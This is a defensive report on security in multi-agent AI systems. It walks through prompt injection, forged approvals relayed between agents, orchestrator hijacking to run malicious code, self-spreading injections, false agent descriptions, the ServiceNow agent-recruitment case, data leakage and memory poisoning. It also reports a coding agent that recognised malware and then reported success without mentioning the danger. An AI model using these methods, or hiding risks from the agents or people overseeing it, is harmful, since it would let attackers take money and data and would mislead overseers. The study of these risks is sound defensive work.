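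Agents that share a model do not fail independently. In the extreme case, an attack that works on one agent in a fleet of 100 works on all of them. If each agent has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise is then also 1%, but when it happens the attacker gets the whole fleet. On average one agent is compromised, the same as if the agents failed independently. Real fleets fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme, since their agents have different instructions and read different things.

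Repeated attempts against Opus 4.6 were far from independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. Presumably attempts succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and hardly ever in others.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. infosecge's *Comment and Control*, a security blog, describes how Aonan Guan, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong successfully used one family of injections against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. *TRUSTFALL* (April 2026), a small simulation of a company with three connected business systems, found something similar. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 30 harmful scenarios, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 took harmful actions in five. Both small models failed the same scenario,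 which involved hijacking a notification to a supplier. In another, a false claim of authority in the name field of a user record led to the approval of a $62,000 purchase order. An invoice company would have to distrust the fields of its supplier database too, because suppliers provide much of the data in them.

### When a compromise costs less

The 63% figure gives a compromised translator the same weight as a compromised payment agent. A better measure is the expected loss, which is each agent's chance of compromise multiplied by what an attacker could take through it, summed over all the agents. This sum is correct on average whether or not the agents fail together.

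A general agent with a 1% chance of compromise in a year and access to £1 million has an expected annual loss of £10,000. If that access is divided equally among 100 agents, each with the same 1% chance of compromise, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × £10,000, which is still £10,000. The company has exchanged a rare large loss for more frequent small ones, but if all the agents run on a model that fails everywhere at once, it can still lose the full £1 million in one incident.

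The gain comes from giving the most exposed agents the least access. Suppose the mail reader has a 1% chance of compromise and can reach only £10,000 worth of confidential invoices, while the payment agent controls the other £990,000 and attackers can reach it only through the mail reader. If a compromised mail reader gets a false payment through with probability *q*, the expected loss is

£100 + £9,900 × *q*.

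When *q* is 0, the fleet's expected loss is £100, a hundredth of the general agent's. When *q* is 0.1, the loss is £1,090, which is still a large improvement. When *q* is 1, the payment agent acts on every request it receives, so the loss is £10,000 again and the company is no safer for using five agents. The amounts are invented, but in general, separating tools reduces the damage only to the extent that agents with powerful tools refuse bad requests from the other agents.

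### Excess access and standing credentials

Few companies seem to limit access this carefully. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for the security vendor Cequence. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% gave agents access according to least privilege. Much of that confidence therefore seems unfounded. The 65% in the title covers any action outside an agent's intended scope, not just attacks.

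Developers often give agents more access than they need because it is convenient. For example, a developer might accept an accounting system's default permissions, which let the agent delete records as well as add them. The agent never deletes records in normal work, so nobody notices the extra permission until an attacker finds it.

Permissions can also last longer than an agent needs them. A standing credential works until somebody cancels it, so a payment agent that needs the bank for a few seconds per invoice can reach it at any time. Only 34.2% of the surveyed organisations checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it acted. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or access the agent had inherited. Respondents also said that 30% of their agent projects had stalled or ended at the pilot stage. According to Mascellino, many of those pilots had received credentials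 and access to live systems that nobody then removed. An abandoned invoice pilot, for example, might still be able to read the mailbox.

A hijacked agent can also leak its credentials. Straiker, a security vendor, describes a case in which an agent processed a malicious document and the stolen data included credentials from the agent's record. Such a leak is worse than a single false action because an attacker with a working token can use the service directly. To end the intrusion, the company has to cancel the token as well as repair the agent. Keeping credentials out of the text a model reads prevents them from leaking this way.

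OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that quickly became popular, shows the risk of giving an agent broad standing access. It connects to more than 50 applications and can operate its owner's email, social media and messaging accounts. Ethiack, the security-testing company that Monteiro runs, used its own AI agent to test OpenClaw's code and in less than two hours found a flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The flaw could have let an attacker take over a user's assistant and, through it, every connected application.

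Researchers found the flaw that Monteiro describes, and he reports no theft through it. His company sells the kind of testing that found it. Still, the case shows that attackers can take over an agent through an ordinary bug in the software around the model, a risk that injection rates can miss. A model that resisted every injection would not have helped. Whether the attackers used a bug or an injection, the agent's permissions would have determined the damage. Monteiro recommends minimal permissions for agents and a person's approval for payments, changes to supplier details and new access.

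### Malicious and altered tools

An agent's tools can themselves be the source of an attack. Companies get many of them from outside, as MCP services or as skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes including programs, that an agent loads for a certain kind of job. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the company installs and doesn't have to send the company any messages.

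A malicious MCP service can do harm in two ways. Its code can misuse whatever the agent sends it, for example by keeping a copy of each invoice it converts to another currency. The service can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before using the tool. Malicious instructions are even riskier in a skill, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so training a model to distrust commands in documents offers little protection. If the skill includes a program, that program may run with all the access of the machine the agent works on.

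Tools need repeated checks because they can become unsafe after a company approves them. The publisher of an outside service, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account, can change the service's code or descriptions. An honest service may also start returning content from a new source that strangers can edit. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping a list of approved tools, fixing the version of any they run themselves, and holding back changed descriptions until someone has reviewed them. If a service is hosted by someone else, the customer can compare its descriptions but can't see whether the code behind them has changed.

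Dividing the tools among agents can limit what a malicious tool can do. In the general agent, the description of a currency converter is in the same record as the banking tool, so a malicious converter could try to direct payments. If only the ledger agent loads the converter, the same description reaches an agent that can write entries but can't send money. The fleet still depends on as many outside publishers, though, and a tool shared by several agents gives an attacker a way into all of them. To benefit from separation, a company would therefore keep outside tools away from the payment agent and avoid installing the same skill across the whole fleet for convenience.

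## How agents come to trust one another's messages

A payment agent with no outside tools still takes requests from the orchestrator, so an attacker who can influence those requests doesn't need to reach the bank directly. The payment agent should refuse bad requests, but it often has little to judge them by, because the text it receives may not show who first wanted the action or why. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as top-down trust, in which subagents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently.

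### A forged approval

Suppose a dishonest supplier, already on file, bills the invoice company £4,000 for boxes that nobody ordered. The ledger agent would normally reject the invoice because no purchase order matches it. The supplier therefore adds a sentence saying that the purchasing manager has approved the charge as an exception. The sentence could then travel through the fleet like this:

1. The mail reader lists the invoice details and adds "approved by purchasing manager". It leaves out the fact that only the supplier says so.
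2. The orchestrator reads this as a decision the company has made, and tells the ledger agent to record an approved exception.
3. The ledger agent sees an instruction from the orchestrator, which has the right to give it, and writes the entry.
4. The payment agent finds a valid entry for a supplier on file, below its limit, and pays.

The claim gained authority because each agent judged it by the agent that sent it, and by the second step nothing showed that it came from the supplier. No model followed a hidden command, and no agent exceeded its permissions. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem spread over several agents, with the payment agent using its authority for someone who has none.

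A general agent could make the same mistake, but it would still have the supplier's own sentence in its record when it decided whether to pay. The fleet's payment agent never sees that sentence. A fleet can reduce this difference by keeping each claim's source attached to it, so that the report reads "the supplier states that the manager approved this". The ledger agent could also check the company's own purchasing records for the approval.

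### From entry point to failure

The review by Yang and colleagues offers a way to describe such attacks by where the attacker starts, which interactions the attacker's influence passes through, and which system-wide failure results.

| Part of the attack | Categories in the review | The forged approval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Outside the system; an authorised user; control of a member agent; control of shared infrastructure, such as the orchestrator | Outside, as the sender of an invoice |
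| Interactions crossed | Entry to the system; messages; stored information; transfer or use of authority; group decisions; monitoring and intervention | Entry, messages, the ledger entry, the payment |
| Resulting failure | Spread beyond the entry point; lost independence between agents; a corrupted group decision; a diverted goal; a leak; action beyond the authority originally given; loss of service | A payment nobody authorised |

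A single starting position can lead to several failures, and there can be more than one route to the same failure. A filter on the invoice mailbox, for example, would not stop a false approval that entered through the supplier database. Yang and colleagues found plenty of research on attacks that spread between agents or manipulate group decisions, but little direct evidence on agents gradually steering each other away from an authorised goal or attackers exhausting resources that the agents share.

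### Removing the interaction

An attack that succeeds against a fleet might have succeeded just as well against one agent. Yang and colleagues therefore ask what happens to the failure when the agents cannot interact.

The company could apply this test to the forged approval by sending the same false invoice 100 times to the fleet and 100 times to a general agent with the same model, tools and information. If both pay 20 times, the fleet has *inherited* a weakness of the single agent. If the general agent pays 20 times and the fleet 60, interaction has *amplified* the weakness. If only the fleet pays, the failure comes from the way the agents *combine*. Some failures, such as collusion, have no single-agent version, so the researcher has to keep the fleet and change the relationship in question, for instance by cutting the link between two agents.

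Few researchers make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 studies whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, researchers studied effects that called for a comparison with a single agent, but they ran that comparison in only six. In 36, they studied effects with no single-agent version (some studies did both), and in 12 of those they varied the relationship they were studying. The other studies still show that their attacks succeed, but they can't show that dividing the work among agents made the system less safe.

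The audit also found that attack success rates from different benchmarks are not comparable. Thirteen works calculated such a rate, but they counted different events, and a rate per message can differ greatly from a rate per run. Of the 44 works, 42 tested systems with a fixed set of agents, so they provide little evidence about fleets that agents can join or leave during the work.

### Injections that copy themselves

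Some early research tested whether an injection could spread beyond the one agent that reads outside material. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built chains in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote. They paired 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, malware links and manipulated content) and tested data theft separately. Some injections included a command for each agent to pass the malicious instructions on, while the baseline injections did not copy themselves.

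When every agent could see the full message history, self-copying raised the success rate of the three simpler attacks by about 14% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often, because any agent that failed to pass the text on would stop them, while attacks that didn't copy themselves rarely got past two agents. For data theft with longer chains and full histories, the attacks without self-copying did slightly better, probably because reproducing the text added to the agents' work.

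GPT-4o was more dangerous than GPT-3.5 when compromised, because once it accepted malicious instructions, it carried them out more accurately. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the malicious text, while GPT-3.5 had more often got the instructions wrong.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. The injection started in one compromised agent and reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 in the largest by about turn 11. Each compromised agent meets one partner per turn, so their number can at most double each turn, which is why a town five times as large took little more than twice as long. Each agent recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, so the injection soon died out when it did not manipulate its own importance score.

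Those models are now old, and newer ones are harder to infect this way. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one compromised agent, which could message the others, in a team of six coding agents. They had refined its instructions over many rounds to make an idea spread, but it wrote its own messages. A harmful idea, the supremacy of AI over humans, took hold with DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more easily. A short warning in each agent's instructions made the agents almost immune.

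The ideas also spread less when the compromised agent could reach the team only through one intermediary. This result somewhat overstates how much the layout helps, because the researchers had refined the compromised agent's instructions in a team where all the agents could talk to each other. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Attacks can also spread through shared files and agents' memories. In simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack that used both, with help from an outside service the attacker ran, reached 60% to 80% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna.

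### Hijacking the orchestrator

An attacker who deceives one agent can exploit another if the orchestrator sends the work to an agent able to do it. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this control-flow hijacking. Control flow is the order in which a system carries out its steps. Agents send each other results and status reports, such as whether a step worked and what went wrong, and the orchestrator uses these reports to decide which agent to call next. In the attack, a malicious web page or file leads the agent reading it to report a false problem, and the orchestrator tries to solve it by calling an agent that can run programs. The reading agent "launders" the attacker's request by passing it to the orchestrator as a trusted agent's report.

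Triedman and colleagues tested three widely used frameworks with models from 2024. The user innocently asked the system to look at a web page, and the attack counted as successful if the system ran the attacker's program. Each figure in the first four columns comes from 60 attempts.

| Framework and orchestration | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary indirect injection |
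|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, simpler orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not reported |
| AutoGen, agents in fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five arrangements. These don't all match its figures for individual models, whose simple averages run from just under 50% to about 77%. By either set of figures, the attack worked far more often than the three older injection methods tested for comparison. It also got around the models' refusals. GPT-4o systems refused 72% of the time when the researchers openly asked them to run malicious code, and they never completed the task.

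In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and wrote a warning into the code. It then reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the danger, and the orchestrator had the program executed.

The study does not show whether the attack depends on interaction between agents, because it compared different attacks on the same systems and did not try the new attack on a single agent with the same tools. The arrangement in which agents ran in a fixed order, with no orchestrator choosing the next one, was about as vulnerable as the others. Some of the danger therefore comes simply from having an agent that runs programs in the same conversation as an agent that reads the web.

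*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of getting 18 models to install malware. Seventeen models did so when the user's own prompt contained the instructions, and 15 did so when a single agent found them hidden in a document. All 18 did so when one agent read the document and passed the request to a second agent that could run commands.

Fifteen of the models already had this weakness when working alone. The other three, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models, resisted the document when working alone but complied when the request came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust their peers too readily. Another possible reason is that the second agent's only job was to carry out the instructions it received. They also counted a model as vulnerable if at least one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. Over 18 attempts, a model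 that failed only 5% of the time would have about a 60% chance of being counted as vulnerable, so the finding that all 18 models were vulnerable does not mean that every request succeeded.

A broader study, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), tested 14 routes of attack through a six-agent system. The success rate of injections fell from 31.2% to 4.2% when the researchers added four defences to the architecture.

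### Who speaks, who authorises and who acts

The forged approval blurred the differences between delivering a message, having the right to approve a payment and being able to request one. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the three separately, using the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. An agent may pass on a message saying the claim has been approved, even though the agent has no right to approve it. The company's policy might require signatures from two of three designated people or services. Even with those signatures, the money moves only if an agent requests the payment and the payment tool accepts them.

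The study's measure of protection is the *authority cut*, the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a false claim past the policy:

κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|,

where *Q* is any group of signers that can authorise action *x*. If one signature is enough, the cut is 1. If the policy needs any two of three, it is 2. Adding more agents that only forward messages doesn't change the cut, however many times the claim changes hands.

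Zhu and colleagues ran separate experiments on each part, using simulated tasks and four models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick. In the first, they sent a message by different routes but kept its final wording the same. None of the 27 comparisons met their standard for a large effect, a difference of at least ten percentage points. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, switching routes in one setting cut the rate of wrongful actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude, but raised it by 6.7 for Llama. The final wording seems to matter more than the number of agents the message has passed through, though these routes differed in several ways at once.

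Another experiment tested whether proof of the sender's identity and delegated authority helped agents make better decisions. This proof made Claude and Nemotron choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false, and the increase was similar when it was true. The models relied more on the message but got no better at telling whether it was true, because the true and false versions looked identical to them. Other labels had erratic effects. A verified name without delegated authority cut Nemotron's wrongful choices from 50% to zero, while a label that conferred no authority raised them to 83.3%.

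The clearest result came from the last step, in which the researchers gave the models claims with invalid proofs of authorisation, such as ones that had expired or lacked a signer. Nemotron requested the action in 52.1% of these trials and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The tool carried out none of the requests, because ordinary software checked the proof before acting and rejected every invalid one. The design of the check guaranteed that outcome, so it isn't evidence of how the models behave. The gap between requests and outcomes shows that measuring only one of them can be misleading.

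The check can't establish whether a properly signed claim is true. In a final test with Llama, false claims never got through when the attacker controlled too few signers and always did when the attacker controlled enough. Claude and Nemotron were left out because they failed the test's preliminary checks on behaviour, so the result confirms how the mechanism works and little else. In the invoice company, a payment tool that required the purchasing manager's signature would stop the supplier's invented approval, but not a false invoice that the supplier had tricked the manager into signing.

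### False descriptions

The agents discussed so far already know which agents they are working with. With A2A, an orchestrator can also find an unfamiliar agent by reading its Agent Card, a published description of its provider, skills, address and security requirements. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) notes that the agent reading a card "may verify its signature", so the check is optional. Even a valid signature would show only who published the card, and the publisher could still exaggerate what the agent does.

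An attacker can therefore copy a trusted agent's identity or advertise a skill to attract work. If the invoice company looked for an agent to convert currencies, a false card could lead it to send its invoices to a stranger. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) sorts such manipulations into ten kinds and cites a controlled test in which altered cards redirected orchestrators to services the attacker ran. The orchestrator's model also reads the card's description, which can carry an injection just as a malicious tool description can.

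Labels affect an orchestrator's choices even inside one organisation. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that served the user. They could change each subagent's displayed model name, quality tier or model family without changing the model behind it. Swapping the family labels made orchestrators obtain the risky subagent's response nearly three times as often.

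In one run, the user wanted to free disk space with a cleaning program, not knowing it would delete far too much. The orchestrator gave the job to a subagent falsely labelled as a member of the orchestrator's own model family. The subagent that really belonged to that family only inspected the program, and another subagent checked the work after the program had deleted the files.

Across 16 combinations of model and software, orchestrators acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of cases where another subagent had contradicted it. The figure was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its two set-ups and 100% for Kimi K2.6. Such cases seem to have been uncommon, since the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 of 27,826 runs. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed with human experts well but not perfectly. Of the three remedies that Mao and colleagues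 tried, hiding the identity labels from the orchestrator helped most consistently. A company can do that easily, because an orchestrator choosing between the company's own agents needs to know their tools and permissions but seldom their brand.

### Agents that recruit each other at ServiceNow

Discovery can connect agents that nobody meant to connect, as happened in a commercial product from ServiceNow. The company sells software for handling companies' internal requests, such as IT support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can look for other agents to help with a task. The security company AppOmni found that an ordinary employee could use this feature to read records that the employee had no right to see.

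Its researcher, Aaron Costello, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents for an administrator. One summarised and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then used an account with few privileges to file a ticket containing malicious instructions. When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the malicious one, where the low-privileged user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user an administrator's role and to send data out by email.

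Three default settings made the attack possible. The standard models supported discovery, ServiceNow grouped agents deployed in the same place into one team, and it marked each new agent as discoverable. The agents also ran with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, here the administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket. As a team, they therefore let text from a low-privileged user trigger actions with an administrator's privileges, even if each agent's role was sensible on its own.

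ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings that November and quoted Costello as saying that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the case as research into a risk and not as an incident, so the listing is not evidence that anyone used the method to steal data. AppOmni mainly recommends that a person approve actions by powerful tools and that agents with unrelated jobs be put in separate teams. Neither measure requires the product that AppOmni sells to monitor for such behaviour.

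### Fifty links or 1,225

The case also shows why it matters how many agents can contact each other. If 50 agents communicate only with a central orchestrator, the fleet has 50 links. If every agent can message every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so 50 agents have 1,225. Doubling the fleet to 100 agents doubles the links in the first arrangement to 100 but roughly quadruples those in the second, to 4,950.

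At each link, a message can lose its source, and the receiver has to decide how far to believe it. A security team could write a rule for each of 50 links and review them all in a day or two, but it could not do the same for 1,225. Automatic discovery makes the problem harder to see, because a company that adds a fiftieth discoverable agent to a single team creates 49 possible links without defining any of them. Splitting the 50 agents into five closed teams of ten would reduce the number of possible links to 225.

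A fleet with fewer links between its agents is not necessarily safer. In a star layout, every message between two specialists passes through the orchestrator, which may rewrite it, and Triedman and colleagues' attacks worked well against systems arranged this way. The orchestrator is a convenient place to check messages, but the company has to add those checks.

### When several agents agree

One check is to ask more agents. The orchestrator might have three agents examine a suspicious invoice and pay only if all three call it genuine. How reliable their agreement is depends on whether each agent could have been wrong independently of the others.

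Suppose each agent accepts 95% of genuine invoices and 10% of false ones, and half of the suspicious invoices are genuine. One acceptance multiplies the odds that an invoice is genuine by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which makes the probability about 90%. If the three agents make their mistakes independently, three acceptances multiply the odds by 9.5³, or about 857, and the probability rises to 99.9%. But if the agents always give the same answer, the probability stays at about 90% because the second and third acceptances add no information.

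Agents in a fleet can easily end up near the second case. Copies of one model tend to find the same false document convincing. Different models can also agree for a bad reason if they all rely on the same source, such as the mail reader's report that the purchasing manager approved the charge. Yang and colleagues count this loss of independence as a security failure in itself, and point out that it can happen without collusion. They also cite research in which every report was true but the selection of reports led the group to a false conclusion, so checking each message for accuracy would not have caught the problem.

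Formal voting rules don't remove the problem. A classical result guarantees a correct group decision only if less than a third of the members are faulty or malicious, so a group of seven can tolerate at most two. If all seven agents run on the same model, an injection that works on one may work on all of them, in which case the limit gives no protection. The authority cut also depends on the signers being independent. A policy that needs two of three signatures nominally has a cut of 2, but if one program holds two of the signing keys, an attacker has to compromise only that program.

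Extra opinions are most useful when they are based on different evidence. A second agent that searches the purchasing system for the manager's approval, without first seeing the mail reader's report, can catch the forged approval even if it runs on the same model as the mail reader. Three more agents that read the same invoice will probably repeat the supplier's claim.

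## How data moves and leaks between agents

The messages that can carry a supplier's false claim to the payment agent also carry the company's own data. The mail reader sees bank details, prices and contract terms, and at each handover it may pass on more than the next agent needs. Data can therefore spread through a fleet even without an attacker.

### Six routes through a fleet

Data moves between agents by six main routes. The table describes a typical set-up in which the company has added few controls of its own.

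| Route | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What it usually loses about its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task message | The receiving agent, and any agent that relays it | Until the receiver's record ends | Who first asked for the work, and why |
| Summary | Every agent that receives it or a later summary of it | As long as any record or file that includes it | Which source made each statement, and what the summary left out |
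| Shared memory | Every agent with access to the store | Across tasks, until someone deletes it | The document and task it came from |
| File | Any agent or person with access to the folder | Until someone deletes every copy | Which sources the agent used to write it |
| Tool result | The agent that made the request (the service also sees the request) | Until the agent's record ends, though the service may keep a copy | Which parts a stranger wrote |
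| Log | Administrators, monitoring software and sometimes an outside company | As long as the company's retention rules require | Why the agent needed the data |

Suppose the packaging supplier mentions in an email that it is short of cash and would like to be paid early. The mail reader puts this in its summary, the orchestrator saves it to shared memory as "supplier in financial difficulty", and another agent repeats it in a monthly report. The logs record all of this, so there are now five copies, and deleting the email removes only one. Someone who reads the report a year later can't tell that the supplier said this in confidence, or when it was true.

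### Private data behind a clean answer

A company that checks its fleet for leaks often looks only at what the fleet shows its users. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much such a check misses. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and company administration, such as booking a patient's follow-up appointment. A typical task came with 29 private fields and needed only three of them. If any other private field appeared in an answer, a message or the shared memory, the researchers counted a leak there.

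They ran the tasks on five models, both with a single agent and with a coordinator that gave work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The table shows the percentage of two-agent runs that leaked.

| Model | Final answer | Messages between agents | Clean answer, but a leak inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 28.1 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9 | 67.8 | 41.3 |
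| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 96.2 | 48.7 |
| All five | 27.2 | 68.8 | 41.7 |

The paper describes 41.7% as the share of violations that a check on final answers would miss, but that figure is a share of all runs. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, such a check would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak.

The leaks had little to do with attacks and mostly happened because agents passed on too much data. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, half of the tasks involved no attack, and messages leaked data in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 66.3% under the strongest attacks. This contradicts their explanation that attacks partly caused the high overall rate, which they based on a smaller test without attacks that found leaks in only 28% to 35% of runs.

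None of these messages left the system. El Yagoubi and colleagues count unnecessary sharing as a leak because data-protection laws require organisations to limit it, though they acknowledge that it isn't the same as a breach. Their comparison with single agents is also uneven. They compare the single agent's 43.2% leak rate, which covers only final answers, with the team's 68.9% for answers, messages and memory together. The single agent also handles the private fields, but the benchmark doesn't count that as exposure. The study is good evidence that adding a second agent does little to contain data unless something limits what the first one sends, but it doesn't show that a general agent would have kept the data safer.

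Requests to outside tools are more worrying because the tool may belong to another company. In a smaller test with 100 tasks per model, agents put unneeded private data in these requests in 62% to 86% of tasks, and they put it in their logs even more often.

Filtering the final answer doesn't prevent leaks inside the system. On a separate set of tasks, a filter cut leaks in answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. A prototype that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. But task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents lost data they needed.

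There is little published guidance on the problem. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats and found that data leakage was the second least covered of nine categories. They drafted the threats with generative AI, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

### Permitted facts that add up to a secret

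A fleet can also reveal a secret that none of its messages contains. Suppose the invoice company has agreed to pay its packaging supplier 70p a box and wants to keep that price confidential. It adds an enquiries agent to answer suppliers' emails. The mail reader may tell this agent how many boxes an invoice covers, for questions about deliveries, and the ledger agent may tell it the total owed, for questions about payment. The enquiries agent learns that the invoice covers 6,000 boxes and that the company owes £4,200. It can now work out the price:

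£4,200 / 6,000 = £0.70.

Nobody asked either agent for a price, so a rule against disclosing prices would not have applied. If a rival supplier then asks whether 68p a box would be a competitive offer, the enquiries agent has the information to answer. The company could avoid this by letting the ledger agent release only the date a payment is due, which is all that most suppliers want to know.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) uses the term compositional privacy leakage for cases where someone can infer private information by combining answers from several agents. In one example, the first agent can match a customer number to John's name, the second has a record that this customer bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and the third has insurance claims that show no diagnosed heart condition. Someone who questions all three can infer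 that John is worried about his heart.

The researchers built 119 scenarios of this kind, some with a secret to work out and others with a harmless fact. An attacking agent running Qwen3-32B questioned the other agents one at a time. It started with a correct plan of what to ask, so the results are close to an upper limit on what such an attacker could learn. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of secrets the agents protected and the second is the percentage of harmless questions that succeeded.

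| Model answering the questions | Step-by-step reasoning only | Each agent considers the questioner's aim | Agents vote on each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1 / 68.9 | 88.8 / 57.1 | 86.5 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1 / 65.9 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 89.9 / 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 / 63.6 | 94.2 / 61.6 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With reasoning alone, the Qwen agents gave up 68.9% of the secrets and answered 68.9% of the harmless questions. Gemini's two rates also matched, at 65.9%. These agents apparently didn't distinguish between the two kinds of question, because each answer looked harmless by itself. GPT-5 protected 92.1% of secrets once each agent had a list of sensitive combinations and a history of earlier questions. The same information didn't help Qwen, which protected only 29.8%.

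Voting balanced secrecy and usefulness well. Any agent could block an answer, and all of them could see what the others had been asked and revealed. But this shared history puts the separate facts in one place, where an attacker who hijacks any voter could read them. Patil and colleagues didn't test that risk.

### Memory that outlasts its source

Shared memory can preserve information that an attacker planted, as well as data the fleet was right to hold. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference could leak every later invoice, even after someone has deleted the email.

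The tests used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. One tool result in the first task contained malicious instructions, and the attacker did nothing after that. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with one of five open-source memory systems. The figures below are percentages from the basic version of the attack.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks in which memory returned it | Runs in which the agent later acted on it | Poisoned retrievals that included newer entries |
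|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 45.7 | 39.7 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 38.7 | 37.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.2 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 14.5 | 21.9 |

Nearly every system stored the poisoned text almost every time, so the large differences in outcome came from later steps. Graphiti, for example, kept the full text but searched only short facts extracted from it, which often left out the instructions. Even when memory returned the poisoned text, the agent acted on it in no more than about a quarter of cases.

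The last column matters most for cleaning up. After an agent acts on a poisoned entry, it may save a description of what it did, and that description becomes a second poisoned entry. In 0.9% to 8.0% of poisoned retrievals, depending on the system, memory returned only these newer entries, so deleting the original would have made no difference.

The tests each followed one agent's memory over time, so they don't measure how poisoned entries spread between agents. In a fleet with a shared store, the ledger agent could retrieve an entry that came from an email only the mail reader had opened. *SMSR* (2026) describes a similar problem in stores that serve several users, where one user's input can affect the answers others get.

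Commercial assistants have this weakness too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user, and that the assistants could still use those memories after the content was gone.

Checking each entry before saving it catches only some attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) tested entries that look plausible individually but do harm when an agent retrieves them together, and others that have no effect until a particular situation arises. At the invoice company, one entry might state that the purchasing manager can approve exceptions by email, and another that the packaging supplier has an exception. Neither would look suspicious, but together they could get a false invoice paid.

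A poisoned entry that no agent has used yet can still do harm later, so *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) separately measures how often retrieved poison enters an agent's prompt, how many agents receive it, and how much remains active after a quiet period.

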